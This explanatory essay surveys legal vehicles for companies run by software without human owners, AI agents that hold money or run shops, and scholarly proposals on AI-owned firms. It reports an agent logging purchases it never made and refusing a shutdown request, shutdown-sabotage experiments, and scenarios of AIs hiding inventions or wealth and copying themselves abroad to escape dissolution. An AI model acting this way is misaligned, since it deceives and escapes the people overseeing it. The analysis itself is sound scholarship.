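Many crypto projects went to the Cayman Islands for a legal entity. The Cayman legislature created the foundation company in 2017 with wealthy families in mind. Matthew Taber, a professional director there, told Cayman Compass, a local newspaper, that the form was meant to compete with the Swiss foundation. Crypto lawyers soon noticed its "combination of corporate form, orphaned ownership and tailored governance models".

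A Cayman Islands foundation company is a legal person like any other company, but under the *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)* (2025), its founding document must prohibit distributions of profits or assets to members as members. The document must also describe the company's objects, which "may, but need not, be beneficial to other persons". Keeping an AI system running would apparently qualify as an object, though it might not for a Swiss foundation.

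The Cayman act also expressly allows a company to exist permanently without members, a possibility Bayern had to infer from the LLC statutes. A foundation company may cease to have members if its founding document allows this and it still has at least one supervisor to take their place. Losing its members does not affect the company's existence or powers, but it cannot admit new ones later unless its constitution expressly permits that.

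The condition is fairly easy to meet. Under the act, anyone other than a member counts as a supervisor if the constitution guarantees them a vote at general meetings, even if they have no power or duty to supervise anything. A supervisor may also be a director, so one person could fill both roles without independent oversight.

The directors manage the company, personally or through delegates. Unless the constitution provides otherwise, they owe their duties to the company alone. Members, supervisors and anyone else the constitution names are "interested persons". The directors must give reports and accounts to any interested person who asks in writing, and an interested person may sue the directors on the company's behalf. Any beneficiaries have neither right by default. The company has no duty to pursue its own objects unless its founding document declares one and says who may enforce it.

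The model constitution attached to the act is stricter. It requires at least two directors at all times and, after the founder's death, at least two supervisors who are not directors and are "able and willing" to supervise. The supervisors may inspect the company's records and demand explanations, but they must use their powers only in the interests of the company and its objects. However, founders can ignore the model, and it allows companies to serve as directors and supervisors.

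Founders have less freedom in choosing the secretary, who must hold a Cayman licence to provide company management services. A foundation company may not accept a gift until its secretary has given notice that there appears to be no objection under the laws on money laundering and terrorism. If the company breaks this rule, its directors can go to prison for up to five years. They face the same maximum sentence if they knowingly let the company dispose of assets when that would leave it unable to pay its debts.

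Software could run such a company if the founder wrote bylaws requiring the directors to carry out token votes or the output of a program. The Cayman Islands act obliges directors to follow the bylaws as far as the law and the constitution allow. But a director who might go to prison over an unlawful payment has good reason to check the program's output, much as a Swiss director would.

If the directors stopped dealing with the company's business, or the last supervisor died, the company would not automatically end. A director or officer could ask the Grand Court to appoint replacements or wind the company up, and so could the secretary unless the constitution forbids it. The act requires directors and officers to apply when there are too few working directors, but not when there are too few supervisors, so a company could go without a supervisor for years if its directors preferred that.

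Cayman Finance's *Cayman company and partnership registrations reach record levels* (2026), from the islands' financial industry association, gives the latest count. The register held more than 1,660 foundations at the end of 2025, of which about 90 percent, or roughly 1,500, were foundation companies. New registrations fell from a record 590 in 2024 to 475 in 2025. The year-end total does not quite match the Compass's earlier report of more than 1,700 foundations at the end of October 2025, up from 790 at the end of 2023.

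Most of these companies serve crypto projects, according to the Compass, though wealthy families use them too. Investment International's *Cayman Islands see surge in crypto foundation registrations* (2025) reported that at least 17 crypto foundation companies had treasuries above $100 million and together held around $10 billion. Cayman Finance attributes part of the growth to legal developments abroad that showed the risks of running a DAO without a legal entity.

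These figures overstate how much wealth is ownerless. A foundation company may keep its members, and a member may also receive money as a beneficiary. The model constitution lets a living founder appoint and remove directors, choose the beneficiaries and wind the company up, all for the founder's own benefit. Such a company is closer to a family trust than to Bayern's vending machines.

Foundations in civil-law countries, whose legal systems descend from continental European codes, have worked without members for much longer. Panama's private interest foundation, created by a 1995 law, holds property for a stated purpose or for beneficiaries. Its council must consist of at least three people or a single company. The foundation may own shares but may not trade as a regular business, so a founder who wanted it to control a business run by software would have to put that business in a company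 the foundation owns, as with the trust-owned LLC.

### DAO statutes in the United States and the Marshall Islands

American states mostly based their DAO laws on the LLC. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 73, Senate* (2021) defined a DAO as an LLC formed under a special chapter. It originally let founders choose to have the company "algorithmically managed", which assigned management to the smart contract instead of the members. This was very close to Bayern's proposal, but Wyoming amended the chapter in 2022.

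The current text of Wyoming Statutes *§ 17-31-109* (2026) gives management of the company to its members, or to "the members and any applicable smart contracts", so smart contracts can share in management but cannot replace the members. The smart contracts must also be updatable, which prevents a founder from making the company's instructions permanent.

Under *§ 17-31-114* of the Wyoming Statutes, a Wyoming DAO must dissolve if all of its members have withdrawn, if it has approved no proposals and taken no action for a year, or if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Any interested party may ask a court to dissolve it, and the court must do so if it finds that one of these events has happened. Under the uniform LLC act, by contrast, only a member can apply.

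The *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) added a legal form for associations of at least 100 members who share a nonprofit purpose. The association can own property, make contracts and be sued, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. Its "governing principles" may consist partly of smart contracts and voting algorithms. By default, anyone who acquires a token with voting rights becomes a member.

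The association may run a profitable business, but it must use the profits for its nonprofit purpose or set them aside for it. The act imposes no deadline for spending these reserves, so the association could accumulate wealth for a long time. Members receive no dividends, but the association may give them reasonable pay for services, which can include voting, and may buy back their membership interests if its rules allow. Generous use of these exceptions could look much like sharing profits.

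| Vehicle | Are members required? | May code manage it? | May it pay profits to members? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman foundation company | No, if its founding document allows this and it has a supervisor | Directors manage it, but may delegate | No | Winding up, including by court order if its directors or supervisors stop working |
| Wyoming DAO LLC | Yes | Only alongside the members | Yes, as its articles and smart contracts provide | No members, no human control, a year of inactivity, a majority vote or an event its documents specify |
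| Wyoming nonprofit association | At least 100 | Code can form part of its governing rules | No, apart from pay, buybacks and a final distribution | A method in its rules, a member vote or a court order; below 100 members it may convert to an ordinary association |

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, kept the 100-member minimum and the ban on dividends.

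Tennessee followed Wyoming's original approach more closely in 2022. At least one member must sign the formation papers of a Tennessee "decentralized organization", but the founders may then choose management by smart contract. The organization is an LLC, so it can distribute profits. A majority vote, an event written into the code or a year of inactivity can end it. Tennessee's law is therefore more useful than Wyoming's to a founder who wants software to manage the company, although the company still starts with a member who could ordinarily claim its profits.

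Utah's act, in force since January 2024, makes a DAO a distinct kind of legal entity instead of a type of LLC. The DAO's members are the people with governance rights, usually through tokens, and they vote while smart contracts carry out the rules. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that already had a large business registering foreign-owned companies and ships, passed its DAO law in 2022. A DAO can register there as an LLC with members and leave some or all of its management to code. It may distribute profits only if it registers as a for-profit company.

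### How close these vehicles come to Bayern's design

Banks, lawyers and courts in the Cayman Islands now deal every week with property that nobody owns in the ordinary sense. This weakens the objection that a company without members is absurd. It gives much less support to Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes, because nearly all the entities that hold such property still have human directors, supervisors or token holders, and none is a full test of a zero-member LLC that a program runs by itself.

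Like Vermont's blockchain statute, the Cayman and Wyoming laws may even count against him. For a company that might lose all its members, Cayman legislators required a supervisor and Wyoming legislators required dissolution. But each legislature was writing a new form for a particular industry, so these conditions are weak evidence of what an ordinary LLC act allows. Wyoming's requirement of human control also applies only to companies that declare themselves DAOs (Wyoming Statutes *§ 17-31-104*, 2026), so a founder could avoid it by forming an ordinary LLC there.

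Token voting is also a weak guarantee of human control, because a smart contract checks only that a voter has the right key, which a program can hold. If programs acquired most of a DAO's tokens, they could outvote the people who held the rest. Wyoming's section on dissolution does not specify how much influence a person needs to have "control", so it is unclear whether one outvoted human would be enough to prevent the company's dissolution.

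Wyoming's nonprofit association might allow something closer to Bayern's design. Each of the 100 members must be a "person", but that term includes corporations, trusts and other commercial entities, and no member has to be human. A founder could form 100 LLCs, enrol them in the association, and then make the association the only member of each LLC. This would repeat Bayern's cross-ownership on a larger scale and add a ban on dividends. A judge might doubt that 100 shell companies had joined by "mutual consent" for a common purpose, as the act requires, and could order the association to dissolve.

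Even Wyoming's explicit rule depends on somebody noticing a breach. When a DAO LLC loses its last human controller, the statute requires the company to file a statement that it intends to dissolve. Instructions to keep the business running would not lead a program to file one. The company would then continue operating until an interested party discovered that no human was in control and went to court.

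## AI agents that hold money or run businesses, 2024 to 2026

A company run on Bayern's plan would have to earn money, pay its bills, sign contracts and stay in good standing with the state without human help. This was mostly hypothetical when he published the idea in 2014. Since 2024, several developers have let AI agents try parts of this work with real money. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, to choose and carry out actions.

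### Truth Terminal's wallet

The best-known "rich" AI is Truth Terminal, a chatbot created in 2024 by Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in Wellington, New Zealand. It posts jokes, manifestos and artwork on social media. According to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), Ayrey asks the bot about its desires and works to fulfill them.

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the bot Truth Terminal $50,000 in Bitcoin. index.vn, a Vietnamese site, reports that he attached no conditions and that the bot responded first by asking about buying a yacht. That October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), inspired by the bot's posts, and sent some of the tokens to the bot's wallet. The bot began posting about GOAT after another user encouraged it to, and the token's price rose sharply. IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia,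 valued all GOAT tokens at more than $400 million and the bot's 1.93 million tokens at more than $832,000.

Estimates of the bot's wealth vary widely. According to index.vn, the wallet had grown to $40 million about six months after Andreessen's gift. Such estimates are the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, but a large holder who tried to sell everything would drive that price down. The money also came from a gift and a speculative craze. Income from selling file storage, which was supposed to sustain the program in Maxwell's StorJ proposal, would have been much better evidence that software can support itself.

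Ayrey held the keys to Truth Terminal's wallet. IQ.wiki quotes him as saying that he managed it and would transfer it to a legal entity. He also influenced the bot's output by selecting among branches the model generated, as he describes in the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

In January 2025, Ayrey sold some of Truth Terminal's holdings of the token Fartcoin. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that the sale was private and that the buyer had to hold the tokens "responsibly". The proceeds went toward buying more of another token, GOAT. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* links the sale to legal and tax considerations, because existing law treated the bot's growing holdings as Ayrey's personal property.

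Ayrey's solution was a nonprofit foundation to hold the tokens and the bot's intellectual property. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, calls it the Truth Collective, dates it to early 2025, and describes it as a temporary holder until AI systems can own property and pay taxes. IQ.wiki calls it the Truth Terminal Foundation. But *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, published in October 2025, says he was still building it. It is unclear whether the foundation has since received the tokens, so the safest assumption is that a human still owns them.

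### Holding the key and owning the coins

Ayrey could have made the bot independent at once by having its server generate a new private key, moving all the tokens to that key's address, and keeping no copy of the key. The bot would then have had complete control of the tokens, since nobody else could have spent them.

A program cannot hold legal title, so title to the tokens would have stayed with Ayrey. He would presumably still have owed any tax on them. If he had gone bankrupt, his creditors could have claimed the tokens, but neither he nor they could have moved them.

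Andreessen's gift also went to something that could not own money, so in law he most likely gave it to Ayrey. If a court decided instead that the gift had failed because it had no recipient, the money would still belong to Andreessen.

Legal title to tokens can also change while the same person keeps the key. Ayrey could sign the tokens over to the foundation and keep managing the wallet as its custodian. The foundation would own them, and he would be misusing its property if he spent them on himself. To prevent that, the foundation would need to move the tokens to an address whose key he had never seen, because he could have kept a copy of the old key.

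A foundation or an LLC would therefore solve the problem of who holds title, but it would make the bot independent only if its governing documents required the people running it to follow the bot's decisions.

### Agents with vending machines

Bayern's first example was a network of vending machines, which is also the business that developers have tested most. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, created Vending-Bench, in which a language model manages a simulated vending business. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic and Andon Labs followed it in mid-2025 with Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small real shop in an office. Vending-Bench tests whether a model can keep a business going for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about how a model would run a real company, which has customers who try to cheat it.

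Andon Labs also set up a vending machine run by an AI agent in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the giveaways included a PlayStation 5.

Petersson gives a much more positive account of the machine at Anthropic's office. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that within six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He has an interest in that conclusion because Andon Labs now offers Pion, an agent meant to run any company by itself.

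Lichtenberg also describes a more informative trial, held before a conference in June 2026. About 25 of *Fortune*'s editors and reporters asked Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, to buy supplies for attendees, and tried to make it fail. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana. It also rejected a request that one editor had tried to make look official with a letter forged by Claude on hotel notepaper. But it could not keep up with dozens of orders at once. It lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

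The two newsroom trials were small and differed in many ways, so they are only modest evidence that agents have become harder to swindle. The false records might be more serious for a company with no members, because nobody but the agent would be checking them. An agent that recorded an unpaid annual fee as paid could let the state dissolve the company.

Vendo also refused a staff member's request to shut itself down and return control to a human. This mattered little because Andon Labs was running the trial, but if a company's founder had left, there might be nobody with the authority to overrule such a refusal.

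### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, prints, games and candles. The company's founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, a corporate credit card, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* lists Luna's responsibilities as inventory, pricing, opening hours, supplier contracts and the choice of two human employees.

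By September Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and the shop's sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. At that rate of loss, roughly $8,000 a month, the original money would last about a year, while the shop's lease runs for three years.

A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on December 2, shows the shop's tablet displaying "$26,247.21". KQED does not explain the number in the caption, but if it was the remaining cash, the losses had sped up during the autumn.

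People at the shop do more than the publicity suggests. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna, the AI manager, repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

Luna recommended dismissing a worker after repeated warnings, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time* (Pandey, 2026). Newspapers therefore overstated Luna's role in August when they reported that it had become the first AI to fire a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) notes that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself.

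The Andon Market website advertises an "AI-owned boutique" and has a message signed "Luna, Owner". *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, from the local broadcaster KTVU, more accurately describes the people who gave Luna the money as the shop's owners. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Andon Labs also supplied the money, and its founders signed the lease, so the legal owner is almost certainly Andon Labs or a company it controls.

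A landlord has good reason to prefer this arrangement. If the tenant had been a memberless LLC with $100,000 and no other backing, it could have run out of money with most of the lease still to pay. Even if Bayern's company could legally sign a lease, landlords might want a guarantee from somebody richer.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on similar terms. It signed the lease and then had an agent called Mona run the business, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Petersson told *Fortune* that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. This is the closest any of these trials has come to testing whether an agent can keep a business compliant with regulations, though a human-run company was still responsible for it. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, repeats the company's report that Mona ordered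 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

### Agents that form companies

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company called Aineko LLC in Ohio. According to JBizNews, ClawBank claims that nobody directly instructed the agent to do this, and that the agent obtained an employer identification number (EIN), the tax number a business needs for most purposes. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said that to ClawBank's knowledge no agent had done this before. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats the story as unproven, which seems right.

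Enthusiasts have also exaggerated what it would mean. Claw Times (2026) reports that the LLC "belongs to the agent itself", but an agent cannot own an LLC, just as Truth Terminal cannot own its tokens. The same article says a human must co-sign the initial filing. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026) names Conder as that human and as the LLC's legal guarantor, but it is a personal blog and cites no source for this.

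Federal tax rules make it likely that the application named a human. Anyone applying for an EIN must name a "responsible party" who owns or controls the business and manages its money. According to the IRS page *Responsible parties and nominees*, this must be "a person, not an entity", except for government bodies. The IRS also requires that person to have a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number. Manfred could not have met these conditions, so the form either named a human, most likely Conder, or was wrong.

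Commercial services now offer something similar to anyone. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, announced that an agent using Meow, a financial technology company, could form an LLC in any American state and open a bank account for it in one conversation. By default, the agent cannot move money by itself, and the customer sets the limits. Elsewhere Meow states that an AI agent cannot be the verified account holder or the "accountable signer". A human must pass the bank's identity check and can then, according to Meow, issue a digital key that lets the agent operate the account autonomously. Meow has a commercial interest in promoting the service, but little reason to exaggerate the need for a human.

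### A human name at the start

AI agents can now do most of the everyday work that Bayern's company would require. They can order stock, set prices, pay suppliers and interview job applicants, although they do some of this badly. The evidence that an agent can make a steady profit is much weaker. Vending machines are the most promising case, but the favourable account of them comes from the company that supplies the agent.

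A founder could therefore follow his plan today with commercial tools. The founder would form the LLC, appear on the tax form as its responsible party, pass the bank's check, give the agent access to the account and then leave the company. Each form requires a human at the beginning, but it is less clear what happens when that human leaves.

The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require a business to report a change of responsible party within 60 days. A company with no members and no human manager might have nobody eligible to name as its responsible party. The AI agent running the company could hire someone and give them enough control to qualify, but a human would then be in charge of the company's money again.

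Otherwise the agent could file nothing and leave the founder's name on record. The company would be breaking a federal reporting rule, but that alone would not end its existence, which depends on state law. Its bank account might also keep working as long as nobody asked whether the founder was still there.

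## Scholars' rules for AI that nobody owns, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent needs a human name on a form to get a tax number or a bank account, but the forms do not determine who must own the company afterwards. Since 2023, some scholars have argued that putting an AI system inside a company is enough to make the system accountable. Others would require a human owner, who might be the system's creator, whoever captures it, or a person named in a public register.

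### A company as a defendant

The law professor Daniel Gervais and the AI researcher John Nay took the most permissive view in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in *Science* in 2023. They argued that the laws of several American states do not clearly prevent an AI system from operating a company, and that acting through a company would make the system easier to hold to account, because people it harmed could sue the company.

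The plaintiffs in the Ooki and Lido cases lacked that advantage. But a defendant is useful to a victim only if it can pay, and a judgment changes a program's behaviour only if losing money makes the program's goal harder to achieve.

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), Frank Fagan, a law professor in Houston, doubts that the law is so permissive. He writes that companies without human managers are "likely prohibited" and that the law requires humans at the top of every chain of ownership. This is roughly right for corporations, whose directors must be human, but too strong for LLCs, and in a long footnote he largely accepts Bayern's reading of the uniform LLC act.

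### When an AI system has no owner

Fagan is more interested in software whose owner has disappeared. He imagines a program that collects news stories, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. If the record of its ownership were lost, the newsletter would keep going out, but the tax authorities would not know whom to tax. An ownerless program that prepared tax returns could undercut competitors that paid tax, and might eventually replace them. The economist Tyler Cowen had worried in 2023 that people would program an AI system to serve them and then deliberately renounce ownership.

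Cowen also suggested that nobody owns an AI system that another AI created without instructions. Fagan disagrees. He would treat the new system as owned if anyone can trace it to a human or company, however independently it operates. He would treat it as ownerless only if nobody can trace it, perhaps because its creator lost track of it, another program created it without identifying information, or somebody designed it to be anonymous.

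Fagan's main example is a program called Orphan AI, which does have a traceable creator. A company named Parent, Inc. builds it to search patent databases for new inventions that would connect existing ones, and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI finds several such inventions and does not report them. It sets up a company, Orphan, Inc., which uses the inventions to make medical diagnostic software and earns a large profit. He assumes for the sake of argument that the law lets Orphan, Inc. exist without human owners or managers.

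He would give Orphan, Inc. and its earnings to Parent under the doctrine of accession, which assigns a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest to the owner of the money that earned it. When two owners' goods are mixed together, the product goes to whoever supplied the more valuable input. Parent supplied Orphan AI itself, without which there would have been no software to sell.

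Fagan admits that none of these precedents fits very well. Unlike a calf, which needs its mother, a program can run indefinitely and far away from its creator. The philosopher David Hume listed separate and independent existence among the reasons for treating a thing as the more important part of a whole, which would favour Orphan. Fagan therefore argues on economic grounds that Parent would invest less in building such programs if it could not keep what they earned. He rejects dividing the earnings for the same reason.

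The investment argument is weaker when a creator loses a program by accident. In Fagan's illustration, a program is worth 100 to its creator and costs 91 to build. A creator who expected a 10 percent chance of losing it would value it at 90 and not build it. But a creator who never expected to lose it would build it anyway, so a rule returning lost programs to their creators would do little to encourage investment.

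For untraceable systems he proposes two other rules. If the program runs on a private server that only one firm uses, that firm should own it. If it runs on a commercial cloud, it should belong to the first person who decrypts it and takes control, as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who captures it. A cloud provider such as Amazon has no more reason than anyone else to improve a stray program on its machines. Laws against unauthorized access to computers would have to change to allow such captures.

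The accession rule encourages investment, but it makes the creator responsible for taxes and harm, so the creator of a risky program has a reason to hide the connection. The capture rule makes hiding less attractive, because a stranger could take the program. However, it wastes effort when several people try to decrypt the same program and only one succeeds. And nobody will capture a program that is worth less than the cost of decrypting it, or one that does only harm. Fagan suggests that governments or charities offer bounties for those programs. Bounties might work, but they could also tempt people to release programs secretly and collect the reward for capturing them.

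Fagan's rules suit software with no traceable owner much better than they suit Bayern's company. In Bayern's arrangement, the founder transfers the program to the LLC, which then owns it. A stranger who decrypted the program would be taking the company's property and would get no title to its bank account. Accession would not easily return the company to its founder. The founder gave up the profits on purpose, so the law does not need to let the founder keep them to encourage the investment. Fagan's rules would apply to the money only if a court first refused to recognize the company.

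### The algorithmic corporation

Fagan's rules mostly apply after an AI system has gone astray. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) instead propose registering a human owner before the system does any business. Their algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", would be a new kind of company that AI systems run and humans own.

They begin with a story set in 2030. A man lets the Claude app speed up his home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another developer's model, and works with a group of cheap open-source agents that examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and the remaining systems all report that they stayed within his instructions.

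The story contains two separate identity problems. The "thin" problem is to find the human behind an AI system's action, so that a court can decide whether that person was careless. The "thick" problem is to work out which AI system acted, meaning which lasting unit with a coherent set of goals. The seventeen copies of Claude might count as one such unit or as seventeen.

Courts can ignore the thick problem of identifying which AI to punish as long as punishing humans is enough. Arbel and colleagues argue that it will not be, because people use AI agents precisely to avoid supervising every decision. They compare punishing only the human to punishing Walmart, but not the employee, for an employee's murders. A penalty can deter an AI system only if it falls on the unit whose goals it would frustrate. Similarly, if one identical twin always takes the blame for the other, punishment won't deter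 a guilty twin who doesn't care what happens to the innocent one.

An A-corp would own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, like any other company. Its human owner would give an AI manager a private key, and the law would treat whatever the manager signed with that key as the company's act. The manager could issue limited permissions to other programs, for example to spend up to $100 or to read the company's settings without changing them. A bank or supplier would check each signature against a public register, which would also record the owner. Changes of ownership would take effect only once recorded there.

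This solves the thin problem fairly directly, since every signed act can be traced to a company and from there to a person. The solution to the thick problem depends on asset partitioning, which keeps the company's property separate from everybody else's. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gave its key to a program with different goals could lose everything, with no legal remedy. It would therefore have reason to share real authority only with programs whose goals matched its own. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The surviving companies would each behave like a single agent, and no court would need to decide how many AI systems each one contained.

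The first solution is much more convincing than the second, which nobody has tried. The mistakes of Andon Labs' agents make it doubtful that current agents would guard a key as carefully as the theory requires. A badly run A-corp that started with a large fund might also survive competition for a long time.

Even the thin solution works only if AI systems use it, and Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough of them to do so voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car could not have checked its credentials beforehand, and money launderers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require AI agents that deal with the public to register, and to require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

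Arbel and colleagues would keep human owners mainly for accountability. Owners could lose what they had invested, and would be liable beyond that if the company was a cover for fraud or had far too little money for its business. Owners who told the AI system to break the law, or built it negligently, would be liable for their own conduct. Unlike LoPucki, Arbel and colleagues think companies run by algorithms would make crime harder, provided each had a named owner. A 2026 draft bill in Delaware also requires an owner.

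### Something to lose

Two of the three scholars behind the A-corp, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, had already made a broader case for letting AI systems hold property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which the *Virginia Law Review* published in 2026, they argue that property and contract rights would make AI systems safer. A system with no legal way to get resources has little reason to obey the law, while one that can earn money, keep it and spend it on its goals would lose all of that if caught breaking the law.

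The argument requires only that an AI system behave in ways that tend to achieve some goal and recognize that it needs resources to achieve it, as Arbel and colleagues put it for the A-corp. The system does not have to be conscious or feel greed.

A simple calculation shows what else it requires. Suppose that a program's assets and future lawful earnings are worth $10 million to its goals. It has an opportunity to commit a $3 million fraud, with a 50 percent chance that a court will find out and take everything. The expected loss is $5 million, so the fraud is a bad bet. The result changes in three situations:

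- **The owner takes the profits.** If a human owner leaves only $1 million in the company, the program expects to lose $500,000 and the fraud pays.
- **The program hides its wealth.** If it has moved $8 million to accounts that no court can find, it expects to lose $1 million and the fraud pays again.
- **The prize is much larger.** If the program could gain $50 million, or enough power to escape punishment altogether, $10 million in assets would not deter it.

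The argument also fails for a program that will finish its task next week, because such a program has no use for future earnings. And the argument requires a court to take the property from the same program that committed the fraud, which raises the thick identity problem again.

Arbel and colleagues think other A-corps could help contain a program too powerful to punish. They expect many A-corps to profit from trade, which would give them a reason to help defend the legal order against any A-corp that turned against it. This is plausible if the companies' goals differ and none is much stronger than the rest, but less so if most of them run on copies of the same model.

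They concede in a footnote that a human owner might take all the money out as dividends and close the company. They reply that a sensible owner might let the AI system use some of the assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary, because a well-motivated manager makes the owner more money. Some owners might do that, but the company's incentive to obey the law would then depend on their generosity.

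The two aims conflict because a human owner makes it easier to find somebody responsible but can withdraw the wealth that is supposed to discipline the program. In a company with no members, nobody can take the profits, so the program has as much to lose as possible. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore supports an ownerless vehicle better than the A-corp. It also gives a reason to let such a vehicle accumulate money, since a program with a larger fund would have more to lose.

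### A holding company with a veto

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026), an independent researcher who campaigns for AI rights, tries to keep both human control and the fund by using two companies. An AI system runs the daily business of an operating company, which makes the contracts and holds the assets. A holding company controlled by a human owns the operating company, acts as its director, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. Brensing suggests Cyprus or Malta because they allow one company to be the director of another, and says a Cypriot pilot is under development.

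The operating company's articles would commit half its profits to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible legal recognition of artificial entities. The other half would stay in the company to keep it stable and expand its capabilities. The company would publish quarterly reports and have annual outside audits. Crime, serious security breaches or prohibited work such as weapons development would automatically suspend the AI system's authority. If the company closed, its remaining assets would go to its stated purposes.

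Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that legal personhood for AI would mostly shield the humans behind it from liability. Brensing replies that the holding company keeps ultimate liability. But because the holding company is itself a company, its controller would not normally have to pay its debts. Brensing relies on courts to hold the controller liable when somebody has used the structure to evade the law, as they already do with ordinary companies. The proposal makes the controller easier to identify, but it does not obviously make the controller pay more often.

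The limits on profits are also weaker than they look. Changing the articles would require public notice, consultation and outside review, but according to Brensing, a controller who broke these commitments would mainly suffer damage to their reputation. A purpose trust at least has an enforcer who can go to court. Without one, the fund is safe from its human controller only while the controller cares about public criticism.

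If the controller follows the rules, half the profits accumulate in the operating company indefinitely, and much of the rest could go to campaigning for AI systems' legal status. No human would receive the surplus as an owner, even though a human would be at the top of the structure.

### Whether dissolution is an off-switch

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider the worry that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to turn them off. Most of the paper concerns AI systems that the law might one day recognize as natural persons, with a fundamental right to go on existing. They think companies are an easier case because states create them and can dissolve them at their discretion. On this view, an AI system that is only a corporate person already has an off-switch.

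The legal half of this claim is somewhat overstated, because the uniform LLC act lets a state dissolve a company administratively only for specific failures. But a legislature could add broader grounds, so a state determined to end such companies probably could.

The practical half is weaker, because dissolving a company does not necessarily turn off the program that runs it. Suppose such a company has $5 million in a bank and $3 million in Bitcoin, and copies of the program run on servers in two countries. If the state dissolves the company, a court can direct what happens to the bank account and order the local host to stop the program. But the copy abroad still has the key to the Bitcoin, so it can pay its host, hire a person to put their name on the necessary forms, and start again with a new company.

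Fagan describes a similar problem in his reply to people who would give AI systems legal personhood. Such a system could create untraceable programs that appeared independent and have them secretly send it their earnings. A state that dissolved the visible company would miss these programs.

Arbel and colleagues are less worried about copies. They treat an A-corp's dissolution as the shutdown that matters, because a copy without a company is "effectively unbanked". It has no assets unless the original gives it some, and firms that sell computing power would rather deal with a customer they can sue. This would make it harder for a copy to keep running, and a small or poor one might not survive. But the copy needs only one willing host, and Arbel and colleagues themselves expect some businesses to prefer customers they cannot identify.

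There is also a little evidence that copies affect how AI systems respond to shutdown. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when also told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. If later agents behave the same way, the threat of dissolution might be a weaker deterrent for a program that has a copy elsewhere.

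Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch, which pauses a system and preserves it, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. They argue that a capable system is more likely to accept a pause that it knows to be reversible. This counts against their own shortcut for companies, since they describe dissolution as the corporate equivalent of a kill-switch. A program whose goals depended on its company would have more reason to resist dissolution than a temporary freeze of the company's accounts, and more reason to move money and copies of itself out of reach beforehand.

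A human owner helps with this problem only if they control the machines as well as the company. Brensing's holding company can order a shutdown, but to enforce the order it needs the server passwords and some assurance that the program hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

### The positions compared

The scholars differ at least as much over the surplus as over ownership.

| Position | Must a human own the company? | Who receives the surplus? | Who can end the entity? |
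|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Nay | No | Their argument leaves this open | The state, under ordinary company law |
| Fagan | Yes, directly or through other companies | The creator, if traceable; otherwise the private server's owner or the first person to take control | The owner, once there is one |
| Arbel and colleagues | Yes, and a public register records the owner | The owner, who may let the AI system use some of it | The owner or the state |
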